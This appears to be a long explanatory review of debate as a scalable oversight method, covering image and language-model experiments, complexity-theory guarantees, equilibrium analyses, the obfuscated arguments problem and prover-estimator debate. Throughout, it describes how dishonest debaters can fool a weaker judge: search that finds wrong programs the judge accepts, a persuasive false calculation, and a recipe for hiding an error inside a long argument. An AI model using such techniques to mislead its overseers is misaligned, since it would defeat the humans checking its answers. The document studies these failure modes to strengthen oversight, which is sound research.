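Debate's advantage over full-strength consultancy is weaker support for having an opponent than it looks, because the consultant could have avoided most of the damage by searching less. With both players equally strong, and at whichever strength suited debate best, debate beat the average method by 2.9 points on whitened clothing, 1.9 points on digits, and less than one point on the other four datasets.

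The researchers conclude that when the judge is frozen, the critic acts mainly as a regulariser, something that stops an optimiser from going to extremes. On this reading, the critic keeps the proposer away from the rare sets of cells that fool the judge but does little to help the judge recognise the truth. A separate experiment in the same study is also consistent with this reading, because debate no longer meaningfully beat consultancy once the judge had trained on evidence chosen by the players.

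The frozen-judge results support this interpretation fairly well, but it may be specific to images. Random cells usually contain some evidence for the true class, so averaging over them gives good answers. Random lines from a novel would rarely answer a question about its plot, and averaging over them could favour a wrong answer. Searching less would then not produce a good answer, and a debater would have to find the relevant passage. The image study can't show whether an opponent would do more than limit the search in that case.

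For almost every clothing image, even in the whitened version, some set of four cells would have led the judge to the right class. When a helper took the class chosen by a classifier that saw the whole image and showed the judge the best evidence for it, judge accuracy there rose to 96.8%, compared with 73.6% answer accuracy for debate. But the helper depended on the classifier to supply a good answer. The judge could be persuaded of both correct and incorrect classes, and the players' search included no independent check on which class was correct.

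The two kinds of accuracy also differed. On whitened digits, full-strength debate produced the right answer 93.3% of the time, but the judge's own best guess after the debate was right only 75.8% of the time. To explore this, the researchers gave the players unequal strength. A stronger critic made the proposer's answers slightly more accurate on all six datasets when the players revealed pairs, and on five of six when they alternated. But the judge became less accurate with a stronger critic and more accurate with a stronger proposer.

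A strong critic makes individual debates harder to judge because the proposer's claim is usually true, so a critic who attacks every claim usually shows the judge cells that point away from the truth. The proposer still has to choose a class that can survive this attack, and the true class most often can. A strong critic would therefore be useful for training, where the answer matters more than the verdict, but harmful if people planned to act on the verdicts.

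### Best-of-N for language models

A language model can't list every sentence it might say, so researchers usually strengthen debaters with best-of-N, in which the model writes N candidate statements and keeps the one that scores best. Khan and colleagues, for example, used best-of-16. The method resembles a quantilizer because it can't make any statement more than N times likelier than in a single sample.

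That limit is harder to maintain when training changes the model. *my personal research agenda version 1* notes that each word a trained model writes may differ slightly from what a person would have written. These differences multiply over a long text, until hardly anyone would have written the whole text. A quantilizer's guarantee is then very weak, because it depends on staying close to ordinary human behaviour.

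Simple best-of-N also doesn't account for the opponent's reply. Khan and colleagues replaced one debater's turn with placeholder text and picked the statement that scored best with the judge, while Kenton and colleagues had a language model pick the most persuasive one. In 2026, the scalable oversight team at the research group Arcadia Alignment instead built a small game tree to account for replies when scoring each statement.

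The team used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the debaters and a weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, as the main judge. For each question, the proposer wrote 50 solutions and the critic wrote 50 critiques of each. In some versions, the proposer also wrote 20 rebuttals to every critique. With rebuttals, each question took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500. The judge read each exchange and answered yes or no to whether the solution was correct. The team converted the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" into a score between 0 and 1.

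They then evaluated the tree from the end, as in minimax:

1. For each solution, put more weight on the critiques that lower the judge's score most.
2. Average the judge's scores with these weights to get a value for the solution.
3. Put more weight on the solutions with the highest values.
4. Add up the weight on correct solutions. This is the answer accuracy.

The weights are those that best-of-n would produce. If the team ranks 50 solutions from 1 (worst) to 50 (best), the probability of picking the one with rank r is

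(r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ

Every solution has a 2% chance of being selected when n = 1, and the top solution has an 18% chance when n = 10. The team can vary each player's strength independently, without generating new text, by changing n for the proposer and a separate number m for the critic.

### What the critic added

The experiments covered 28 questions: programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and mathematical statements from miniF2F to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The team chose questions on which the proposer was right at most 60% of the time, to leave room for improvement.

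Without a critic, searching harder raised answer accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the puzzles but lowered it on the programming problems. The proposer's win rate on the programming problems still rose, so the search was finding wrong programs that looked right to the judge. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on the programming and Lean tasks, lowering the win rate and raising accuracy. A rebuttal round raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on Lean.

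A debate also contains more text than a single solution, which might have explained the gains. To check this, the team gave the proposer extra thinking, matched to the length of the longest debate. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on Lean.

Optimising the critic, by contrast, added almost nothing overall. An unselected critique worked about as well as the best of ten, and any difference was within the margin of error. This can happen when stronger critiques widen the gap between two solutions' scores without changing which one the proposer picks. Suppose the judge on its own gives a wrong solution 0.9 and a correct one 0.8. Two critiques lower the correct solution to 0.7 and 0.6, and the wrong one to 0.7 and 0.3. The correct solution then leads by 0.65 to 0.50 with an average critique, and by 0.60 to 0.30 with the strongest critique of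 each.

In a follow-up analysis, a team member separated the benefit of averaging over many critiques from that of selecting the harshest ones. Averaging helped a lot, but selection helped very little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal round. Similarly, in the image study, averaging the judge's opinion over random evidence did nearly as well as debate. The parallel is not exact, because even an unselected critic was told to attack the solution and never concede. Having such an opponent was still useful in these experiments.

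The effect also varied between questions, which the overall result does not show. A stronger critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, because it was more likely to produce a specific input that made the program fail. On another problem, even the best of ten critiques contained no working counterexample, and optimising the critic lowered accuracy.

One of the successful critiques persuaded the judge with a faulty calculation. The problem was to find the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network, and the proposer had guessed a formula. When a weak critique failed to find a counterexample, the judge gave the solution 0.59. In a stronger critique, the critic tested a centre with two neighbours and said that the right answer was 4 while the formula gave 6, and the score fell to 0. The right answer is 5, because the walk takes one step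 to reach the first neighbour and then four more on average to reach the other. The formula was still wrong, so the verdict was correct. But a critic that learned how convincing a specific number can be might use the same technique against correct solutions.

Arcadia Alignment doesn't conclude from this result that stronger critics are useless. The questions may have been too easy, or the proposer's search too weak, for a better critic to matter. The estimates also become noisier as a few critiques receive more of the weight, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The method treats each question separately, but a model in training could learn a trick that fools the judge on every question. The team therefore considers success in this test necessary but not sufficient for debate training to work.

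The critic also had a handicap that training might remove. To save money, the team turned off the debaters' private reasoning, so the critic had to look for flaws while writing its critique. It often reported several flaws, concluded that they weren't flaws, and only then found a real one. By then, the false alarms had made the judge suspicious of the critic.

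## What does theory guarantee if both sides play perfectly?

Search programs only approximate perfect play, but theory can assume it. If neither debater ever made a mistake, the result would depend only on the question, the rules and the judge, so one could work it out without an experiment. Irving and colleagues did this in 2018 using complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a fast computer program and worked out which questions it could settle by judging a debate.

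### From P to PSPACE

Complexity theorists count a program as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as n² or n³ for a question of n symbols. They call this polynomial time. Three classes of yes-or-no problems matter here:

- **P** contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, such as whether a number is prime.
- **NP** contains the problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time, even if the proof is hard to find. A completed sudoku grid proves that the puzzle has a solution.
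- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

P lies inside NP, which lies inside PSPACE. Most theorists expect P to be the smallest of the three, but whether P equals NP was still unsolved in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). If P equaled PSPACE, a fast judge could in principle answer every question in PSPACE alone, and debate would add nothing in this model.

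Let H be the judge's program and q the question. Without any debate, the judge's answer is H(q), which covers the problems in P. Now let Alice make one statement x in favour of "yes". A perfect Alice finds a convincing statement whenever there is one, so the answer is yes exactly when

∃x : H(q, x) = 1

This covers NP, with Alice supplying the completed sudoku. If Bob can reply with a statement y, Alice's statement has to survive every possible reply:

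∃x ∀y : H(q, x, y) = 1

In the holiday debate, x is a destination and y is a rival, so the formula means that there is a destination the judge considers better than every rival. Each further turn adds another quantifier, ∃ for Alice and ∀ for Bob.

| Number of statements | Condition for "yes" | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P |
| 1 | ∃x : H(q, x) | NP |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y : H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
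| A fixed number n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … : H(q, x₀, …) | ΣₙP |
| Grows polynomially with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … : H(q, x₀, …) | PSPACE |

Irving and colleagues state the last row as a theorem. For every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play over polynomially many turns gives the right answer. Their proof takes two sentences because a standard textbook result shows that every PSPACE problem can be written as a formula of this kind. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of all-powerful debaters persuading a fast judge to 1981 work on "alternating" computers.

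Taking turns helps so much because it can reduce a dispute about a long computation to a single step. For example, a program might use little memory but run for 2¹⁰⁰ steps. No judge could follow the whole run, but a snapshot of the program's memory at any moment is short. Alice claims that the program ends with "yes" and gives a snapshot from the halfway point. If her claim is false, then either the first half of the run doesn't lead to her snapshot or the second half doesn't lead from it to "yes". Bob picks a false half, and Alice has to give a snapshot from the middle of that half. After 100 halvings, they disagree about only one step, which the judge can check.

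### Counting the primes up to 16

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to some limit. Suppose Alice says there are 7 primes up to 16, when there are actually 6: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. She must split the range in half and give a count for each half, and the two counts must add up to her total. Because her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong. Bob points to a wrong count, and Alice must split that half in the same way. In the table, the true counts are in brackets.

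| Step | Alice's claim | Lower half | Upper half | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–16 has 7 (6) | 1–8 has 4 (4) | 9–16 has 3 (2) | 9–16 |
| 2 | 9–16 has 3 (2) | 9–12 has 2 (1) | 13–16 has 1 (1) | 9–12 |
| 3 | 9–12 has 2 (1) | 9–10 has 1 (0) | 11–12 has 1 (1) | 9–10 |
| 4 | 9–10 has 1 (0) | 9 is prime (it isn't) | 10 is not prime | 9 |

The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, and Alice loses. She could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but would still have ended up making a false claim about a single number. If she had said 6 at the start, she could have answered truthfully at every step, and Bob would have had no winning reply.

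The judge only has to check four sums and one number, without counting the primes. Doubling the range adds one more sum. For the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, the judge would check 100 sums and one number, while the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, or about a million billion.

Bob's job is much harder than the judge's, because he needs to know which half is wrong. If he picked a half at random each time, his chance of catching the lie about 9 would be only 1 in 16.

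### What the proof assumes

The theorem requires debaters who never miss a winning move. As Li and colleagues note, Bob must be able to tell which of Alice's smaller claims is false, which can take far more computing power than Alice needed to make them. The theorem also doesn't cover almost perfect debaters. Irving and colleagues hope that such debaters would still try to be honest and would only miss some arguments, but they call this hope "far from a solid argument".

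In the proof, the designer can also choose a judge to suit the problem, so it doesn't show that any particular person would be good enough. And the judge has to be right wherever the debate might end. Suppose the judge in the prime-counting debate wrongly believes that 9 is prime but is right about the other 15 numbers. Alice can claim 7 primes and defend that claim to the end. If she truthfully says 6, Bob can steer the debate to 9 and win. A judge who is right about 94% of the numbers therefore gets the count wrong every time. Exact counting is an extreme case, since a single error always changes the answer, but a skilled liar will look for the judge's errors on any question.

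Debates must also end in something that the judge can check. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, modelled debaters who can send any message, true or false, without penalty. They proved that the judge may do no better than with no debate. If the judge ignores the messages, the debaters have no reason to make them informative, and the judge is right to ignore uninformative messages. This is a worst case, and the same game can have better outcomes. Chen and colleagues accept that debates informed the judge in some of the experiments by Khan's and Kenton's teams. The proof shows only that competition alone doesn't guarantee this.

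Questions about random events cause a different problem. Suppose the question is what typically happens when someone tosses a coin 100 times, and Alice describes a run of 100 heads. Each toss is plausible on its own, so Bob can't point to a false step, although the whole run has a probability of about one in 10³⁰. In this simple case Bob could point to the total number of heads, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such evidence always exists. The theorem still holds if the question specifies all the random outcomes in advance, but they think real debaters probably couldn't learn to play that version.

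### How few bits the judge has to read

A polynomial-time judge might still need years to read a debate, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues studied how much of it the judge needs to see. They define the *Debate Query Complexity* of a yes-or-no function f, written DQC(f), as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and transcript combined, for the honest side to be able to force the right verdict every time. The debaters can write as much as they like.

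The main bound concerns circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. If a circuit with s gates can compute f, then

DQC(f) ≤ log₂ s + 3

The proof uses a technique called cross-examination. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output he says is wrong. In a circuit with s gates, the judge reads log₂ s bits for that gate's number, then three more for its output and two inputs. For a circuit with 1,024 gates, the total is 13 bits. Doubling the size of the circuit adds only one bit, because Bob searches for the error and the judge checks only the gate he names.

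The hardest PSPACE problems probably have no small circuit, but the judge's program does. The debaters can therefore hold an ordinary debate first. Alice then writes out every step the judge would take to reach a verdict, and Bob points to a mistake in her account. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question. They also prove that the problems the judge can settle by reading this few bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a slightly larger class in which the judge also gets a short hint that depends only on the question's length.

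The judge can't do much better than this. A judge that reads ℓ bits one at a time, using each to decide where to look next, can reach at most 2ˡ different places. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must be able to reach every one of them, so it must read at least log₂ n bits. Letting the judge choose bits at random and be wrong up to a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

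For a question a million bits long, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the minimum for cross-examination at around 20 bits. The upper bound depends on the judge's program. If the program needed a circuit with a trillion gates, cross-examination would take at most 43 bits, which is still very few.

These numbers do not estimate human working time. The debaters have unlimited computing power and know exactly how the judge reasons, which nobody knows about a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge is a language model or when a question depends on human values. Because the judge reads so little, it also cannot notice its own mistakes, and misreading one of the 43 bits could reverse the verdict.

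### When is the true answer the best one to choose?

These theorems show that the honest side can force the right verdict. In debate training, the debaters also choose which answers to defend, so it matters which answers perfect debaters would choose. We can treat this choice as a separate game. Let v(a₁, a₂) be the first debater's expected payoff when it defends a₁, its opponent defends a₂, and both then argue perfectly. A Nash equilibrium of this game is a pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only its own.

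Kovařík and Carey call a debate *truth-promoting* if the winning answer is correct in every equilibrium and every possible state of the world. For questions with numerical answers, they also define a looser version, *ε-truth-promoting*, which requires the winning answer to always be within ε of the truth. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses a similar standard for training, where every equilibrium must give correct answers to almost all questions.

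A high win rate for the truth against random lies doesn't meet this standard, because one wrong answer may still beat the truth and every other answer. If so, the only equilibrium is for both debaters to choose that wrong answer, and the user always gets it.

A low win rate can also be good enough. If the true answer wins 51% of its debates against each wrong answer, anyone defending a wrong answer would gain by switching to the truth, so the only equilibrium is for both debaters to tell the truth. But the answers may instead form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the truth beats lie A, lie A beats lie B, and lie B beats the truth. If all three wins are certain, the debaters should choose each answer equally often, so they will tell the truth only a third of the time.

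The digit game's precommitment test, in which the true digit had to beat all nine lies, was therefore more informative than a test against random lies.

### A judge with room for only a few facts

Kovařík and Carey apply their definition to the mathematical model described earlier, in which the debaters take turns revealing features of the world. A question asks for some quantity between 0 and 1, such as a probability. The debaters state their answers, a₁ and a₂, and then reveal N features each. They can't usefully lie about a feature, because the judge could check it. The judge's final estimate φ is the average value of the quantity over all the worlds that fit the revealed features. The first debater's payoff is

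|φ − a₂| − |φ − a₁|

so each debater wants its answer to be closer than its opponent's to what the judge ends up believing.

If the true value depends on at most N features, the debate is truth-promoting, because either debater alone can reveal all of them. If it depends on N + 1 features, this guarantee no longer holds. The error can reach 1, the maximum, and for some questions it averages ½. Kovařík and Carey describe three ways this can happen.

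Some questions are unfair to one side. Imagine a program that is safe only if all ten of its components work, and a judge who gives each component an independent 50% chance of working. All ten do work, but each debater can reveal only five facts. The honest debater reveals five working components, and its opponent reveals five irrelevant facts. The judge then puts the probability that the program is safe at 1 in 2⁵, or about 3%, although neither debater has said anything false.

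Other debates are unstable. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of features have the value 1. Until the judge has seen every relevant feature, the chance of an odd number stays at 50%, so both debaters do best by answering ½, which is always wrong. If the judge expects nearly every feature to be 0 and they all turn out to be 1, the judge swings from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other with each new feature. Irving and colleagues suggest looking for such swings in real debates by asking judges for their opinion after each statement.

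A liar can also waste the honest debater's turns by revealing problems that seem fatal to the honest side's case. The honest debater then has to use a turn to reveal the solution to each one, as Bob did with the expedited passport service. With enough such problems, the liar can keep the honest debater from presenting its main evidence. Some problems also take several facts to explain away, so the honest debater needs more turns to answer them than the liar needs to raise them.

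The debates in the 2018 theorem would settle the first two examples. An honest debater could claim that all ten components work, and the opponent would have to name a broken one for the judge to check. If the debaters disagreed about whether the number of 1s is odd, Alice could say whether it is odd in each half of the list, and Bob could pick the half where she is wrong. By repeating this, they would get from 1,024 features to a single one in ten steps. Debaters in Kovařík and Carey's model can't do this because they can only reveal individual facts, not make general claims and defend them. The model's negative results therefore apply mainly to debates in which each side just presents evidence. Kovařík and Carey think that general claims are probably critical to debate's success.

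Even these debates work well if the remaining facts matter little. In one version of the model, the debaters reveal each feature one binary digit at a time, and each feature on the list can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before. The error after N rounds is at most L/2^√N, with √N rounded down, where L is an upper bound on how sensitive the answer is to the features overall. After 100 rounds, the error is less than a thousandth of L.

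### Judges who ignore how the debaters chose the evidence

A judge who allowed for the debaters' choice of evidence would notice that the opponent had five chances to show a broken component and never did. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) shows that small details can matter a lot when the judge ignores how debaters choose their evidence. In its model, several debaters choose in turn between a true and a false answer, and each then presents one piece of evidence per round. Every piece counts equally, except that evidence for the truth is stronger or weaker by a small fixed amount. The debaters mainly want the judge to choose their answer, but they also care very slightly about whether the judge is right.

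Suppose the evidence for the truth is slightly stronger and the debaters would slightly prefer the judge to be wrong. Sornwanee proves that, given enough rounds, an even number of debaters will all choose the truth, while an odd number will all choose the falsehood. The side with more debaters presents more evidence and wins, so the truth's small advantage matters only in a tie, which is impossible with an odd number. Reversing both assumptions reverses the results. With the usual two debaters, the side with slightly stronger evidence wins, whichever side the debaters slightly prefer. The model therefore assumes something close to Irving and colleagues' central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and gives no independent reason to believe it.

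A judge who sees little of the evidence can also compensate by choosing better rules. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) gives the example of a politician who wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage coincided with higher or lower productivity. One economist has 32 historical examples and the other has 8, but the politician has time to check only four from each. Both economists can supply four, so checking the examples doesn't help the politician decide.

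The politician can solve this by announcing an arbitrary preference in advance, such as for countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with more examples is more likely to have some that fit. In the full version, the politician randomly marks about 0.45% of all possible sets of four examples as preferred, separately for each economist. The economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 sets, about 162 of them preferred on average. The one with 8 examples can form only 70 and will usually have no preferred set. If both present preferred sets, a random table published in advance decides the winner, and the economist with about 162 options can almost always find one that wins. Heckett and Conitzer prove that some rule of this kind picks the better-supported side at least 99.99% of the time.

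This accuracy depends on each economist knowing which examples the other has. Without that knowledge, Heckett and Conitzer can guarantee only that the error shrinks in proportion to the ratio between the two sides' options. Deciding whether a given debate has a rule that never errs is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP. The rule measures only how much evidence each side has, so if the false answer had 32 examples and the true one 8, the politician would choose the false answer just as reliably.

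## What if the honest debater cannot find the flaw?

In the debate about counting primes, Bob wins because he always knows which half of Alice's count is wrong. A real debater might know the total is wrong without knowing where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). A dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false answer, and both sides know it contains an error, but neither can say where.

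Suppose the liar's argument has 100 steps, all of which must be true for the conclusion to follow, and exactly one is false. The honest debater is sure that the conclusion is wrong, perhaps because a separate test shows it, but finds every step equally plausible. If the judge has time to examine only one step, the honest debater has to guess which, and the liar wins 99 times out of 100. Even after 69 debates with a random guess each time, the judge has only about a 50% chance of having seen the false step.

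The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because the honest debater may need one too, and the dishonest debater can then insist that it has a flaw somewhere. Whichever side makes the long argument, the judge sees an opponent who objects to it without naming a mistake. Checking a step rarely helps, because almost all the steps in a dishonest argument are correct too. If the judge accepts every argument that nobody has refuted, it will believe the dishonest debater. Rejecting them all would also throw out true arguments.

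### How to hide an error from yourself

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for such arguments that works even if the liar doesn't know where the error will end up. Suppose the liar has to defend a false claim F. It picks another claim, A, that both debaters think is 50% likely to be true, and makes two statements:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these two statements is false. If A is true, the second statement is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first statement is false, and the second counts as true in logic because its condition isn't met. Nobody knows whether A is true, so nobody knows which statement to attack. The liar can split each statement again with a slightly more complicated version of the trick, which adds no new errors. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 statements, each with less than a 0.1% chance of being the false one.

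Large numbers provide a more familiar example. A fast test can show that a number isn't prime without revealing what divides it. RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography, is the product of two primes. A liar could claim that it is prime by saying that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these statements is false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one could use that ability to find the factors. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work on a judge, because the honest debater could explain that a mistake in the short proof behind the test would be easy to spot, while factors are hard to find. They worry more about dishonest arguments that look like honest ones.

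### The physics debates

The problem came up in debates between people. *Writeup* (2020), by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in 2019 with questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems. One question was whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Two people who understood the physics argued before a judge who didn't, and one of them defended a wrong answer. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Early debates in free text didn't work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

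One reason was that dishonest debaters dodged questions and changed the subject, so the team gave debates a fixed structure. In each round, both debaters supported their position with two to four short claims and objected to the other's claims. The next round was about one disputed objection, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

This made ambiguity a bigger problem. In one debate, the dishonest side said that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases and water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the trapped air. If challenged, the dishonest side could defend the claim about displacement by saying it meant the ice alone, then switch to the other meaning to defend the claim about water spilling over.

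The team addressed this with cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of its opponent saved when the opponent made a statement. The copy has no information about which part of the argument was attacked later, so it can't adjust its answer to protect that part. The honest debater then learns which claim to challenge or, if the answers are inconsistent, can show the judge the contradiction. Saving a copy is easy with a language model, but for human debaters, Barnes and colleagues proposed going back and replaying the debate whenever an answer surprised the questioner, which relies on good faith. In theory, cross-examination also extends what perfect debaters can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long.

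The researchers also changed other rules:

| Problem | Rule change |
|---|---|
| Every claim is true, but together they mislead | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| A debater returns to the same question forever | Choosing where the debate goes next costs points |
| A debater exaggerates its confidence | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities, not for wins |

The last change matters because a simple win-or-lose rule rewards exaggeration. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, then 98 times out of 100 a debater who says 99.99% will look better than one who says 98%.

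None of these rules helps an honest debater who doesn't know where the flaw is. Barnes had this problem when she played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, it had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. For the honest side, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. She could have told the judge about perpetual motion, but the judge would then have had to weigh two whole arguments instead of checking one small claim. The team thought weighing whole arguments was less likely to work on subjects the judge doesn't understand.

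By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct a hard-to-detect obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. This shows the problem isn't confined to cryptography. Their work doesn't show how often it would decide a debate, because they reported no win rate and hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. But they were people working by hand, and a debater trained to win would have a strong incentive to find such arguments.

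Honest arguments were also fragile. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two of them, and each already had around 30 statements with less than half of the argument complete. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single statement to side with the honest debater on it. Barnes and Christiano think this happens because experts often know an answer from experience, and can be rightly confident without being able to write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

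They conclude that a judge can trust a large argument only if checking random parts of it would probably reveal a flaw if there were one. The argument must be either short enough to check thoroughly or robust enough that only many errors would make it wrong. Later researchers have developed protocols for both cases.

### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) deals with arguments that are short enough to write out in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes the simplest version of the debate. As in the debates about circuits, Alice writes down every step, Bob points to one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Here some steps depend on human judgement, so Alice predicts what a person would say, and the judge needs at most one human judgement to check her.

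Bob no longer has to guess, because he can check every step himself. In the 100-step example, he would find the false step after at most 100 checks. If the reasoning takes T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, which is only slightly more than doing the reasoning once. Alice can still lose even with unlimited computing power, because her false conclusion requires a false step, and she has written that step down in a form that Bob can check. In this model, lying is therefore harder than refuting a lie. The debate is "doubly efficient" because it keeps the work low for both the honest debater and the judge.

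The result depends on several conditions:

- Alice can write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check.
- The debaters can predict human judgements very accurately.
- Human judgements are correct, apart from random variation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some questions.
- If human judgements vary, small changes in them must not have a large effect on the conclusion.

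To illustrate the last condition, they imagine an AI system reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study because she thinks it is flawed, and predicts that 75% of people would agree. Bob disputes this, so raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%. A long review contains many such predictions, and small errors in them could add up. The proof therefore requires a number K such that

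change in the probability of a final "yes" ≤ K × largest change in any human judgement

The number of human judgements needed grows with K² but doesn't depend on the length of the argument. It can still be too large to be practical. Even with K = 1, the formula in the 2023 protocol gives roughly 20 million judgements on the disputed step, because the judge has to detect errors as small as one part in 600. Proofs like this are rarely optimised to keep such numbers low, so 20 million isn't an estimate of what a practical version would need.

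Length is probably the more serious restriction. A model may have learned shortcuts from an enormous amount of data, and a full justification that people could check might be about as long as the data. Suppose Alice solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each would take 1,000 simpler steps to justify to a person. The full argument has a million steps. The debate would be much shorter if she wrote down her own 1,000 steps, let Bob dispute one, and expanded only that one, for a total of 2,000. But some of her 1,000 steps may be claims whose truth neither debater knows. Bob then can't tell which one to dispute, which is the obfuscated arguments problem again.

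### Making Alice find the error

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keeps this step-by-step expansion but changes who has to find the mistake. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part of the argument is to be true. Alice, the prover, has to show where his probabilities are wrong. The protocol works like this:

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward if a random draw using Bob's probability matches her answer.
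2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. She splits the claim into subclaims. A fixed rule determines whether the claim is true, given which subclaims are true.
4. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
5. The judge compares what these probabilities imply about the claim with Bob's earlier number. Alice gains if the difference is in the direction she named and loses if it is in the other direction.
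6. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2, with larger rewards at each level.
7. At the last level, a person decides whether the remaining claim is true, and Alice gains or loses according to how far off Bob was.

Bob's reward is always the opposite of Alice's. At the last level, let p be Bob's probability, and let v be 1 if the person judges the claim true and 0 otherwise. Let s be +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high", and 0 if she said "about right". Her reward is then

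s × (v − p)

The 100-step argument shows how this helps. Its conclusion is false, so Bob gives it a probability of 0%. He doesn't know which step is false, so he says that exactly one is, with all 100 equally likely. Each step therefore has a 99% chance of being true. His numbers are consistent, because if one step is always false, the conclusion is never true. Alice gains nothing from the comparison in step 5. She then picks a step for a person to judge:

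| Alice says that 99% is | Reward if the step is true (99% chance) | Reward if the step is false (1% chance) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | +0.01 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Too high | −0.01 | +0.99 | 0 |

Alice would have won 99% of ordinary debates with this argument, but here it earns her nothing on average. To achieve this, Bob had to describe his uncertainty correctly, but he didn't have to find the flaw. If he had treated the steps as independent, his numbers would have implied a 37% chance that all 100 were true, and Alice could have gained from the mismatch between that and the 0% he gave.

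Bob also has to know about as much as Alice does. If she knew which step was false and he didn't, she could pick it, say "too high" and gain 0.99. The proof rules this out by letting Bob consult Alice's strategy while he works out his probabilities. He can then choose numbers that she can't tell apart from the truth.

### Why the argument has to be stable

The protocol also has to let an honest Alice beat a lying Bob. Suppose she claims that most of 99 studies support a drug, and 66 of them do. Bob puts the chance of this at 0%. To be consistent, he has to be certain that at least 17 of the 66 sound studies are wrong, though they need not be the same 17 each time. The probabilities he gives the 66 studies therefore average at most about 74%, so at least one study gets about 74% or less. Alice picks that study and says "too low". A person confirms that the study is sound, and she gains at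 least about 0.26.

If only 50 of the 99 studies supported the drug, a single bad one would overturn the majority. Bob could claim that one of the 50 is always wrong and lower his estimate for each by 2 percentage points. Alice's claim would still be true, but she would gain only 0.02 by exposing him. Over several levels, Bob could divide a large lie into errors so small that Alice would gain little by exposing any of them.

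Honest Alice therefore needs an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend too much on small errors. A way of splitting a claim is *ρ-stable* if

chance of a wrong conclusion ≤ ρ × largest error in the probability of any subclaim

This has to hold for errors of every size. A lower ρ means a more robust argument. With 66 of 99 studies in favour, ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 of 99, it is 50, and for the 100-step argument it is 100. Alice also has to know the correct answer to every subclaim that might come up.

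The researchers need stability "only for usefulness, not safety". If Alice is right but has no stable argument, Bob can defeat her, and the protocol rejects a correct answer. If she is wrong, an unstable argument doesn't help her, as the 100-step example shows. The protocol therefore rejects both fragile true arguments and obfuscated false ones, without distinguishing between them as Barnes and Christiano had wanted. This would exclude many mathematical proofs, where one bad step can invalidate the whole proof. The researchers suggest having debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, where a computer can check them, and using the protocol for the rest.

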